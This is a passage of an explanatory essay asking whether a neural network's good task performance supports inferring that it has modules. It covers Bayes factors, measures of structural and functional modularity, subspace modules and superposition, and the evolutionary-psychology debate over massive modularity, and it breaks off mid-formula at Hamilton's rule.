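# Whether task success supports inferring modular structure in neural networks

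## Task success, modules and the inference from one to the other

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network by hand, so good performance does not show how the network organises the work. It may consist of modules, which are parts that each do a distinct job and that one can change or remove with little effect on the other jobs. A car's headlamps are a module in this sense, since the engine still runs without them. Alternatively, every job may depend on nearly everything in the network.

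Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether the fact that evolved minds cope well with their surroundings is a reason to believe that the human mind consists of specialised parts. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, now face a similar question about whether a network's good performance is a reason to believe that it contains modules. They can also inspect the network directly.

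### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 has an activation of 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

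Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four ingredients: an architecture, a set of data, an objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ that scores the network's performance on the data (θ stands for all the weights together), and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

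Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures error, and the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the error grows as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights a little against the gradient, with η setting the step size, and training repeats the step many times from a random start. Without added terms, the objective depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training data get the same score even if their internal structures are very different. Designers can add terms that penalise, say, large weights, and gradient descent may reach some solutions more readily than others, but the basic training procedure does not reward separate parts as such.

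Current language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running list is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update of layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

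$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term has gone in. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads that run side by side. A head computes how much weight each position should give to other positions, then adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. Roughly, heads move information between positions and MLPs transform it in place.

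Engineers define a transformer's named parts, but the network's functions may be divided along other lines. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces. In the attention layers, the pieces with a recognisable function typically spanned several heads.

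### What task success measures

Task success is good performance on a stated task, measured from inputs and outputs alone. The tester runs the network on a finite set of inputs and counts the correct outputs. For example, a test of addition might give a language model 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 and check whether it completes each with the right number.

A score of this kind does not cover inputs outside the test set. Barez and colleagues list several ways it can mislead even on the test set, such as when test questions leak into the training data or a model exploits a shortcut that happens to work on the benchmark. Even if the score is sound and the network can do the task, the score contains no information about what happens between input and output. Two models with identical behaviour may produce it through very different computations.

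Researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network, as Simon and colleagues stress, but the network's complexity makes the recordings hard to interpret. Inferring modules from task success is attractive because it would spare researchers some of that work, or at least assure them that there are modules to find.

### The argument and its three strengths

The inference runs as follows:

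1. The network does the task well.
2. The task divides into subtasks.
3. Systems that do such tasks well have a separate part for each subtask.
4. So this network probably has a separate part for each subtask.

A teacher would divide an arithmetic word problem into reading the sentence, picking out the numbers, choosing the operation and calculating. These are parts of the task, or of one good way to explain it. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* distinguishes explaining a system's capacity by other capacities of the whole system from explaining it by the system's components. A network that solves word problems may also be able to add, in the sense that the whole network gives correct sums when asked, but it doesn't follow that the network has a component that adds. The argument needs Premise 3 to justify inferring the component from the capacity, and Premise 3 is by far the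 most doubtful of the premises.

Evolutionary psychologists defend a version of this inference from task success to modules for minds, arguing that specialised parts solve problems faster and more reliably. For networks, the most direct recent support comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they estimated which neurons mattered most and selected the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. When they replaced the activity of one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in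 other domains. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks, and suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

The conclusion of the argument can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

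In the strongest version of the inference, success *entails* modularity, meaning that no network could do the task without separate parts. A single non-modular network that does the task well would refute this. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied vision models, language models and recurrent networks in which individual neurons serve several functions at once. If a module has to be a group of dedicated neurons, such networks count against the entailment claim. But many of them have separable subspaces (sets of directions in a layer's activations, which need not line up with single neurons), so whether they are counterexamples depends on how "modular" is defined.

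On a weaker reading, success makes modularity *more probable* than it was before. The existence of counterexamples doesn't refute this claim. Whether it holds depends on how common they are, and assessing that takes some arithmetic.

The weakest reading treats modularity as a *working assumption*. Bushnaq and colleagues openly assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise nobody could decompose it into separable functional units. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the field as a whole relies on similar assumptions, namely that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. A working assumption needs no support from task success, but it has to prove useful and be open to failure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the usefulness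 of any particular decomposition as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can falsify.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that split the language model BERT into parts that were both faithful to its behaviour and distinct from one another, but the same method failed on AG News, a collection of news articles. Researchers therefore have to check for such parts case by case, though one method's failure does not prove that there were none to find.

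### The odds test

The middle reading, on which success raises the probability of modularity, has a standard test. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, the rule for new evidence is that posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the present case:

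$$\frac{P(\text{modular}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{not modular}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{modular})}{P(\text{not modular})} \times \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{modular})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not modular})}$$

The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Each row starts from a prior probability of 0.3 that the network is modular.

| Chance of success if modular | Chance of success if not modular | Bayes factor | Probability of modularity after success |
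|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Success is evidence for modules only to the extent that non-modular networks would have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. In the top row, modular networks nearly always succeed, but the others succeed just as often, so success is no evidence for modularity. In the bottom row, success is evidence against it.

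The success rate of non-modular networks also limits how strongly task success can support modularity. A modular network's chance of success cannot exceed 1, so if non-modular networks succeed half the time, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2, and success can raise a 0.3 prior probability of modularity to at most about 0.46. The limit would be higher only if non-modular networks succeeded less often.

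Good performance on a task is weak evidence of modular structure if many kinds of network can learn the task. Orloff and Bloom give an example of how evidence can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. Two people have left blood at the scene of a crime, one of type O, which 60% of the population has, and one of type AB, which 1% has. Oliver, a suspect, has type O. If he was present, the other person must have had type AB, which has probability 0.01. If two strangers were present, the chance of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The Bayes factor for Oliver's presence is therefore about 0.83, so the blood is slight evidence against it, even though his type matches one of the traces, because most other people have that type too.

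The test also requires comparing modular networks with non-modular ones that had the same training and resources. Suppose there are 1,000 trained networks, 300 modular and 700 not, and 90% of each group succeed at the task. Success is then no evidence for or against modularity. If we add 9,000 untrained, non-modular networks with random weights, all of which fail, the chance that a non-modular network succeeds drops to 630 in 9,700, about 0.065, and the Bayes factor for modularity rises from 1 to nearly 14. But the prior probability of modularity also drops, from 0.3 to 0.03, and 30% of the 900 successful networks are still modular, so success shows only that a network was trained.

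Han and colleagues do not have this comparison. Their six capable models have the fine-grained organisation and their one incapable model, GPT-2, lacks it, as one would expect if non-modular networks tended to fail. But GPT-2 also differs from the other six in size, and with only one failing model we cannot tell whether the lack of organisation is related to its size or its failure. The six large language models all have this organisation, so the next one probably has it too. That inference seems reasonable, but it relies on the similarity among large language models and would be just as strong if modularity contributed nothing to their success.

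### Why interpretability depends on the answer

Bushnaq and colleagues write that reverse engineering requires breaking a system into simpler parts that one can study "in relative isolation". This works only if the parts behave the same way in isolation as they do in the system. If a network's output is the sum of two components' activations, *a* + *b*, raising *a* by 1 raises the output by 1 whatever the value of *b*, and an experimenter can study *a* alone. If the output is *a* × *b*, an experimenter who holds *b* at 1 will conclude that the first component passes its signal through unchanged, and one who holds *b* at 0 will conclude that it does nothing. Both measurements are correct, but neither result applies to other values of *b*. The residual stream of a transformer is a sum, but later components transform that sum nonlinearly, so their response to one contribution can depend on all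 the others.

The number of experiments needed to account for such interactions grows quickly with the number of components. If 20 components act independently, 20 experiments that each remove one component are enough to measure their effects. If any combination may matter, there are 2^20 combinations of present and absent components to test, a little over a million, and real networks have far more than 20 components.

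The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), that science succeeds only where nature can be carved at its joints. By joints he meant fairly simple subsystems that can be separated from the rest and still work much as they did in place. Modules meet this condition, but Fodor thought that the central processes of human thought, which form beliefs in light of everything a person knows, do not. He called this very bad news for cognitive science. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same metaphor when it discusses looking for better ways of "carving neural networks at their joints".

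The question also matters in practice. To delete a dangerous capability from a model and keep the rest, an engineer needs that capability to sit in something removable, such as a group of neurons or a subspace.

Fodor's condition is probably too strict for science in general. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that describes coarse aggregate statistics of training, with little detail about individual parts, much as the physics of gases does without following each molecule. A network without modules could still obey laws of that kind. The lack of modules would hinder the more ambitious project of explaining a particular behaviour by the components that produce it. Because that project depends on modules, there is good reason to look for them, but this isn't evidence that they exist.

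## Senses of "modular" and how each is measured

Some researchers call a network modular when its connections form clusters, others when it uses different weights for different tasks. Psychologists often call a process modular when it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. A network can be modular in one of these senses but not another, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

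### Clusters in the wiring

Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between groups. To measure it, researchers treat the network as a graph in which units are nodes and connections are edges. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the connection's weight. $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, $d_i$ is the total strength of the edges at node *i* (its degree), and *m* is the total strength of all edges.

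A standard measure in network science is the physicist Mark Newman's score *Q*. It compares the edge strength inside the groups with what one would expect if edges fell at random between nodes of the same degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group that node *i* belongs to, and δ is 1 if two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. A *Q* of 0 means no more clustering than chance would produce. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses a different measure, the normalised cut:

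$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees inside it. A low cut means strong clustering. (Some definitions halve the sum.)

For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which every unit connects to both units of the next layer. The connections along two chains, $x_1$–$h_1$–$y_1$ and $x_2$–$h_2$–$y_2$, have strength 4, and the four connections that cross between the chains have strength 1. The total *m* is 20. Each chain has an internal strength of 8 and degrees that sum to 20, and edges with a combined strength of 4 leave it. So if each chain is a group,

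$$Q = 2\left[\frac{8}{20} - \left(\frac{20}{40}\right)^2\right] = 0.30 \qquad \text{n-cut} = \frac{4}{20}+\frac{4}{20} = 0.40$$

| Network | Grouping | *Q* | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chains, weak cross-connections | By chain | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Strong chains, weak cross-connections | By layer | −0.375 | 3 |
| All eight connections equally strong | By chain | 0 | 1 |

Engineers can configure each layer of a network separately, so layers are modules in one everyday sense. But units within a layer don't connect to each other, so dividing a three-layer network by layer gives the worst possible cut for three groups.

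The groups in a real network aren't known in advance, so *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* finds them with spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths to place strongly connected units near each other, then groups the neighbours. An algorithm that looks for a low cut will find a fairly low one in many networks, including random ones, so the score needs a baseline. The paper uses 320 copies of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and counts the network as significantly clustered only if its cut is lower than that of every shuffled copy.

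Both scores depend only on the weights, so the choice of test inputs cannot distort them. For the same reason, a cluster may have no recognisable function.

### Weights that do a job

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines a module as the subset of weights responsible for a chosen function, such as solving one part of the original task. It defines modules by weights rather than units because a unit can simply transmit results, so two computations can share a unit and still use different weights.

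They then look for two properties, which they call $P_{\text{specialize}}$ and $P_{\text{reuse}}$. The first is that the network should use different weights for very different functions, and the second is that it should use the same weights each time it performs the same function. Both are matters of degree. A network that lacks specialisation isn't modular on their definition. Reuse brings further advantages. For example, if a network computes both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e* with one multiplier, that multiplier learns from both kinds of example and can handle a wider range of numbers.

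To find the weights behind a function, they train a mask:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function. For a network that can both add and multiply, it might be addition, with the multiplication examples left out.
3. Give each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and run the network with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the probability that each switch is on, starting from 0.9. The objective is the error on the target function plus a penalty for keeping weights. (The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes an approximate one.)
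5. Keep every weight whose switch ends with a probability above 0.5. These weights are the module.

The switches are all-or-nothing because a mask that could scale weights might change what the network computes. The experimenters would then be studying a function they had introduced by training the mask.

Even an on/off mask is trained, though, so it shows only that some subset of the weights is enough for addition, not that the intact network relies on that subset. Csordás and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, removing the addition weights and keeping everything else. If those weights are used only for addition, the inverted network should fail at addition but still multiply. This check works only where the two functions use separate weights.

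For partial overlap they use two ratios. If *A* and *B* are the sets of weights that two functions need,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Suppose addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 400, and they share 80. The first ratio divides the shared weights by all the weights either task uses, giving 80/420, or 0.19, which makes the two tasks look nearly separate. The second divides them by the weights addition needs, giving 80/100, or 0.8, because most of the addition weights also serve multiplication. Nobody knows how much sharing a good network should have, so Csordás and colleagues mostly avoid arguing from overlap alone and measure how far performance drops when they remove weights.

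They tested each property in a setup that favours the opposite result. To test specialisation, they gave addition and multiplication the same input and output units, which encourages sharing. To test reuse, they had the network do two additions with separate inputs and outputs, which discourages it. Typical networks showed specialisation but not reuse, so a network can have one of these two halves of functional modularity without the other.

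### Damage to one job at a time

The inverted mask is a version of double dissociation, a much older test from neuroscience. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs job A and spares job B, while damage to part B does the reverse. Both results are necessary because if damage to one part of a network ruins its arithmetic but not its spelling, arithmetic may just be harder and suffer first from any damage. Finding that damage elsewhere ruins spelling but not arithmetic would rule out that explanation.

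Saha and colleagues turn the test into a number, the double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the drop in accuracy on task *i* after ablating (silencing) the part that should serve it, and $c_i$ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller $s_i$ minus the larger $c_i$, so a good result for one part cannot make up for a poor result for the other. Suppose that ablating part A lowers accuracy by 0.6 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2, and ablating part B lowers it by 0.5 on task 2 and 0.2 on task 1. The index is then 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3.

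Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation in people requires extra assumptions. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, the philosophers Woodward and Cowie list several, including that the patients had the same mental architecture as everyone else before the damage, and that the damage only removed something, without causing the rest of the brain to reorganise. They regard both as doubtful, especially for disorders that begin in childhood.

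Networks are much better subjects in this respect because an experimenter can damage two exact copies of the same network in different places, and the remaining weights stay as they were unless someone retrains them. But Woodward and Cowie also point out that some architectures nobody would intuitively call modular can produce double dissociations, and this problem applies to networks too.

### Modules that are directions

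Ablation can also miss modules that are there. Suppose that two neurons carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, and that a different job depends on each:

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Later layers can recover *a* as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and *b* as $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. An experimenter who silences either neuron spoils both. But the pair of activations is also a point in a plane, and we can write it as

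$$(h_1,h_2) = a\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} + b\,\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2}$$

The amount of activity along the direction (1,1)/√2 is exactly *a*, and the amount along (1,−1)/√2 is exactly *b*. Subtracting the activity along one of these directions removes one quantity and leaves the other untouched. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1:

| Intervention | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Recovered *a* | Recovered *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
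| None | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence $h_1$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence $h_2$ | 2.83 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove direction (1,1)/√2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove direction (1,−1)/√2 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are the network's two inputs and also its two outputs, this is the earlier six-node network with all eight connections equally strong (each weight is 1/√2 in size). No grouping of the six nodes gives a *Q* above 0. The wiring therefore has no clusters, but an experimenter can still remove either job without affecting the other.

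Wiring can also form separate clusters that don't each handle a separate job. Without its cross-connections, the six-node network is two completely separate chains, with a *Q* of 0.5 and a cut of 0. But if one job uses the sum of the two outputs and another uses their difference, silencing either chain damages both jobs.

Saha and colleagues build a hierarchy of definitions around this point. They take a layer's activations **h** and look for a linear map *T* such that **z** = *T***h** splits into three blocks: one for job A, one for job B, and a remainder for everything else that the layer represents. How much freedom *T* has determines the level:

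- **Unit-level modularity:** *T* may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** *T* may rotate the space, so each block is a subspace and the blocks are at right angles to each other.
- **Linear modularity:** *T* may be any invertible linear map whose condition number (the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest) stays below a limit. The blocks no longer have to be at right angles.

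Every reordering is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so a network that is modular at one level in the list is also modular at the levels below it. The two-neuron network above fails the unit-level test but passes the orthogonal one.

A network with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = b$ needs the linear level. Silencing $h_1$ spares *b*, but silencing $h_2$ damages both quantities, since *a* is $h_1 - h_2$. Rotation doesn't separate them either, because the directions that read out *a* and *b*, (1,−1) and (0,1), aren't at right angles. The linear map $z_1 = h_1 - h_2$, $z_2 = h_2$ does. Setting $z_1$ to zero and mapping back gives the activations (*b*, *b*), which removes *a* and leaves *b* intact.

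The linear level is quite a weak requirement in simple cases. If later layers can read *a* and *b* linearly from the same activations, along directions that differ even slightly, some invertible map puts the two on separate axes. The limit on the condition number excludes only directions that nearly coincide. Saha and colleagues impose a harder test on recurrent networks, which process input step by step and carry activations forward. They learn a *T* for which each block suffices for its own task, then set one block to zero at every step and measure accuracy on both tasks. The network passes only if the remaining activity can support the other task through the whole run. Being able to read two quantities at one moment doesn't guarantee this.

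For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues used a different measure. They trained *T* on contrasting pairs, such as the same scene in two painting styles and two scenes in the same style. They then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its content and those in the other shared its style. For sentences, they did the same with meaning and grammatical form. This kind of retrieval shows what information a subspace holds, but not that the model uses the two subspaces for separate jobs. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as a natural next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace impairs only object recognition.

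### Distributed coding and superposition

Two other terms describe how a network stores features, and either property is easy to mistake for a lack of modules. A code is distributed if many neurons help represent a feature. In the two-neuron example, the code for *a* is distributed across both neurons, but *a* can still be cleanly separated from *b*. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations across every neuron in a layer without making them any less independent.

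Superposition means that several features share dimensions, typically because there are more features than dimensions. For example, the same two neurons could also represent a third quantity *c*, with the directions for the three quantities 120 degrees apart. Each direction would then overlap with the other two. If only *b* is active and an experimenter removes the direction for *a*, the signal along *b*'s direction falls by a quarter. No linear map can give each of the three quantities its own axis, because a plane has only two independent axes.

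A network can have large-scale modules even if its individual features are in superposition. Hundreds of features that matter for grammar might share one subspace and hundreds that matter for meaning another, with a lot of interference within each subspace and almost none between them. An experimenter could then remove all the grammar features together with little effect on meaning, but could not remove one grammar feature without disturbing others. Whether a network is modular can therefore depend on how broadly its functions are defined.

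### Encapsulated systems and specialised mechanisms

In psychology, the term "modular" comes mainly from Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor listed nine features of a modular system. It handles a restricted subject matter, runs automatically, has intermediate steps that are inaccessible to consciousness, works fast, is informationally encapsulated, produces shallow outputs, has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. To count as modular, a system must have most of these features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation is more or less essential.

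A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information held outside it while it processes its input. Fodor's example is a parser, which works out the structure of a spoken sentence using only the sounds that reach it and its own store of grammar. Visual illusions provide a simple test of encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal apparently doesn't reach the process that estimates their length.

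Evolutionary psychologists loosened the definition of "modular" to cover reasoning and decision-making, where people plainly combine information from many sources. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban define modules as functionally specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped. Each mechanism accepts only certain kinds of input. For instance, a system for judging how many objects are present can only use a scene that other processes have already divided into objects. Whether a mechanism is automatic or encapsulated depends on what it does. Barrett and Kurzban conclude that asking whether a system "is or is not" modular isn't useful, and would rather ask about its computational properties.

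The philosopher Peter Carruthers also gives up Fodor's kind of encapsulation, replacing it with what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls wide-scope encapsulation. This requires only that there be *some* outside information the system cannot use. His modules must still be dissociable, so that damage to one can spare the others, and other systems cannot monitor their inner workings. Wide-scope encapsulation is a weak requirement, since Barrett and Kurzban themselves presume that no mechanism has access to everything in the mind.

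An older ambiguity underlies these senses. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, traces the idea of a module to the "faculties" of earlier philosophy, such as memory, will and judgement. Some writers used "faculty" to mean just a capacity, so having the faculty of judgement meant being able to judge. Others meant the structures that make the capacity possible. Samuels finds a similar ambiguity in the modern use of "module". If a module is just a capacity, task success does show that a network has a module, but only in the sense that the network can do the task.

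Encapsulation is hard to apply to neural networks. Woodward and Cowie describe a similar difficulty with the brain. Attention, which depends on other regions, can alter early visual processing in area V1, which looks like a failure of encapsulation. Carruthers replied that attention should count as one more input to V1. Woodward and Cowie answer that the claim of encapsulation is empty if any outside influence can count as an input. In a neural network, every influence on a component is literally an input, so anyone who calls a component encapsulated has to specify beforehand which inputs are its proper ones.

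### Sliding between senses

In this part of their chapter, Woodward and Cowie mainly object that evolutionary psychologists find evidence for modules in one sense and then assume they are modules in the other senses too. The senses they consider are dissociability, encapsulation and independent evolvability. A trait is independently evolvable if natural selection can change it without changing much else. Skin colour can evolve this way, but the number of lungs cannot, because the genes and developmental processes behind it also govern the symmetry of the whole body. Woodward and Cowie argue that none of these properties implies any of the others.

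The visual system of the macaque monkey illustrates the gap between dissociability and encapsulation. A well-known map of it shows 32 cortical areas with different specialities, which one could plausibly damage separately, at least to some degree. Judged by dissociability, then, there may be as many as 32 modules. But the same map has 197 links between the areas, about 40% of the possible pairs, and most of the links run in both directions. Either these areas aren't modules, or encapsulation comes in degrees and we have to specify how much of it a module needs.

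Woodward and Cowie's example of the slide is the "cheater-detection module". Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave people the Wason selection task, which asks them to choose the cards that would show whether an if-then rule has been broken. People did better in some respects when the rule governed a social exchange, such as having to earn a benefit. Cosmides and Tooby proposed a specialised module for catching cheaters. Woodward and Cowie accept that people reason differently about such rules, but deny that the experiment gives any reason to think that one encapsulated mechanism is responsible, that it could break down separately, or that it evolved on its own.

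Researchers can likewise mistake evidence for one sense of modularity in networks for evidence of another. In ablations by Han and colleagues, silencing the top neurons for one task mostly spared tasks in other domains. This is evidence that different domains depend on different neurons, but it isn't evidence about whether the wiring is clustered, whether the network reuses the same neurons when a subtask recurs, or whether processing in one domain can use information from another.

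Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and argue that the dispute over massive modularity, the thesis that the entire mind consists of specialised modules, rests on a confusion of this kind. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. The intentional level describes an agent who believes, attends and decides. The functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes cells and chemistry. They argue that Fodor's modules are whatever lies outside the central agent's control, a definition that makes sense only at the intentional level. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" at the functional level for any specialised mechanism. Critics who object that reasoning isn't encapsulated are therefore answering a claim nobody made, and Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend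 giving up the unqualified word.

In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) agrees with Pietraszewski and Wertz that people have used "module" inconsistently, but calls this a Pyrrhic victory. He objects that they rely on false premises, gloss over real empirical disagreements and give too little guidance for avoiding future confusion. For example, some of the evolutionary psychologists they cite define functional specialisation differently, and on one reading of Fodor, his modules don't belong to the intentional level.

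Egeland seems right that a disagreement remains once the terms are clear. Encapsulation restricts the flow of information into a mechanism, and one can define it without mentioning an agent. Two psychologists may agree that people have a specialised mechanism for recognising faces and still disagree about whether a person's beliefs can influence it. That disagreement is empirical, and redefining "module" as any specialised mechanism doesn't resolve it.

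## The argument that natural selection favours modular minds

Evolutionary psychologists don't infer modules from good performance alone. They add a claim about the mind's origin, namely that natural selection shaped it and would have favoured specialised parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Cosmides and Tooby's argument in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. The human mind is a product of natural selection.
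2. To survive and reproduce, our ancestors had to solve a number of recurrent problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates.
3. Modular systems solve such problems more quickly, efficiently and reliably than non-modular ones, so selection would have favoured a massively modular mind.
4. So the human mind is probably massively modular.

"Modular" here has the looser sense that evolutionary psychologists prefer. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, describes a typical module of this kind as an inherited mechanism that all normally developing people share and that is dedicated to a restricted class of problems. To count as a mechanism, it must process information and not just store it, and much of the dispute over Premise 3 is about this requirement.

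### Selection and ancestral problems

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects Premise 1. Woodward and Cowie reject the conclusion but readily accept that natural selection shaped the mind. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that nothing as intricate as the visual system arises by chance, and that selection is the only known explanation for such designs.

Premise 2 concerns what Cosmides and Tooby call adaptive problems, which are recurrent problems whose solution promoted reproduction, however indirectly. Their examples include avoiding poisonous plants, choosing a mate and exchanging favours. Selection can't produce adaptations to problems that haven't arisen yet, so Cosmides and Tooby expect mechanisms that suit the lives of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. Chess and college statistics didn't help those people reproduce, and Cosmides and Tooby think it highly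 unlikely that the mind has dedicated procedures for either. In their view, the ability to do a task isn't enough to suggest a module for it, because our ancestors must also have faced the task repeatedly. For a neural network, the nearest counterpart to these recurrent problems is the set of tasks in its training data.

### Why specialists might do better

Samuels distinguishes two lines of support for Premise 3. One, which he calls the optimality argument, is that specialised mechanisms are better engineering. A mechanism with one job needs no compromise between competing demands, so selection can make it fast and reliable. Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to the body, which has a heart to pump blood and a liver to detoxify poisons. They add that a woman who used her food preferences to choose a mate would choose a very strange one.

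The main example is the vervet monkey, which has three major predators. Vervets climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to search the grass for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each predator because listeners couldn't tell from a single call how to respond. This is a good reason to have three calls and three responses, but by itself it isn't a reason to have three mechanisms, since one mechanism with a list that pairs each predator with a call could produce the same behaviour.

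Optimality arguments also have a general weakness. Selection can act only on the variants that occur in a population, so these arguments require knowing which variants were available and what selection was improving. Samuels points out that we know little about either for psychological traits. Cosmides and Tooby concede that selection doesn't produce perfect designs, but expect it to accumulate good ones over long periods.

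In their bolder solvability argument, Cosmides and Tooby claim that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms (ones that apply to every kind of problem) could not have evolved, because it couldn't have solved problems that our ancestors must have solved. They give three reasons.

One argument for modular minds is that what counts as a mistake differs from domain to domain. Having sex with close relatives is a serious mistake, but so is refusing to help them. A general learner that concluded from the first mistake that it should avoid its relatives would do badly. Cosmides and Tooby argue that no general signal of success tracks reproduction across all domains, and that a general learner therefore has nothing to learn from.

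Another is that some of the necessary facts are unobservable within a lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help relatives can spread only if it respects the rule

$$C < rB$$

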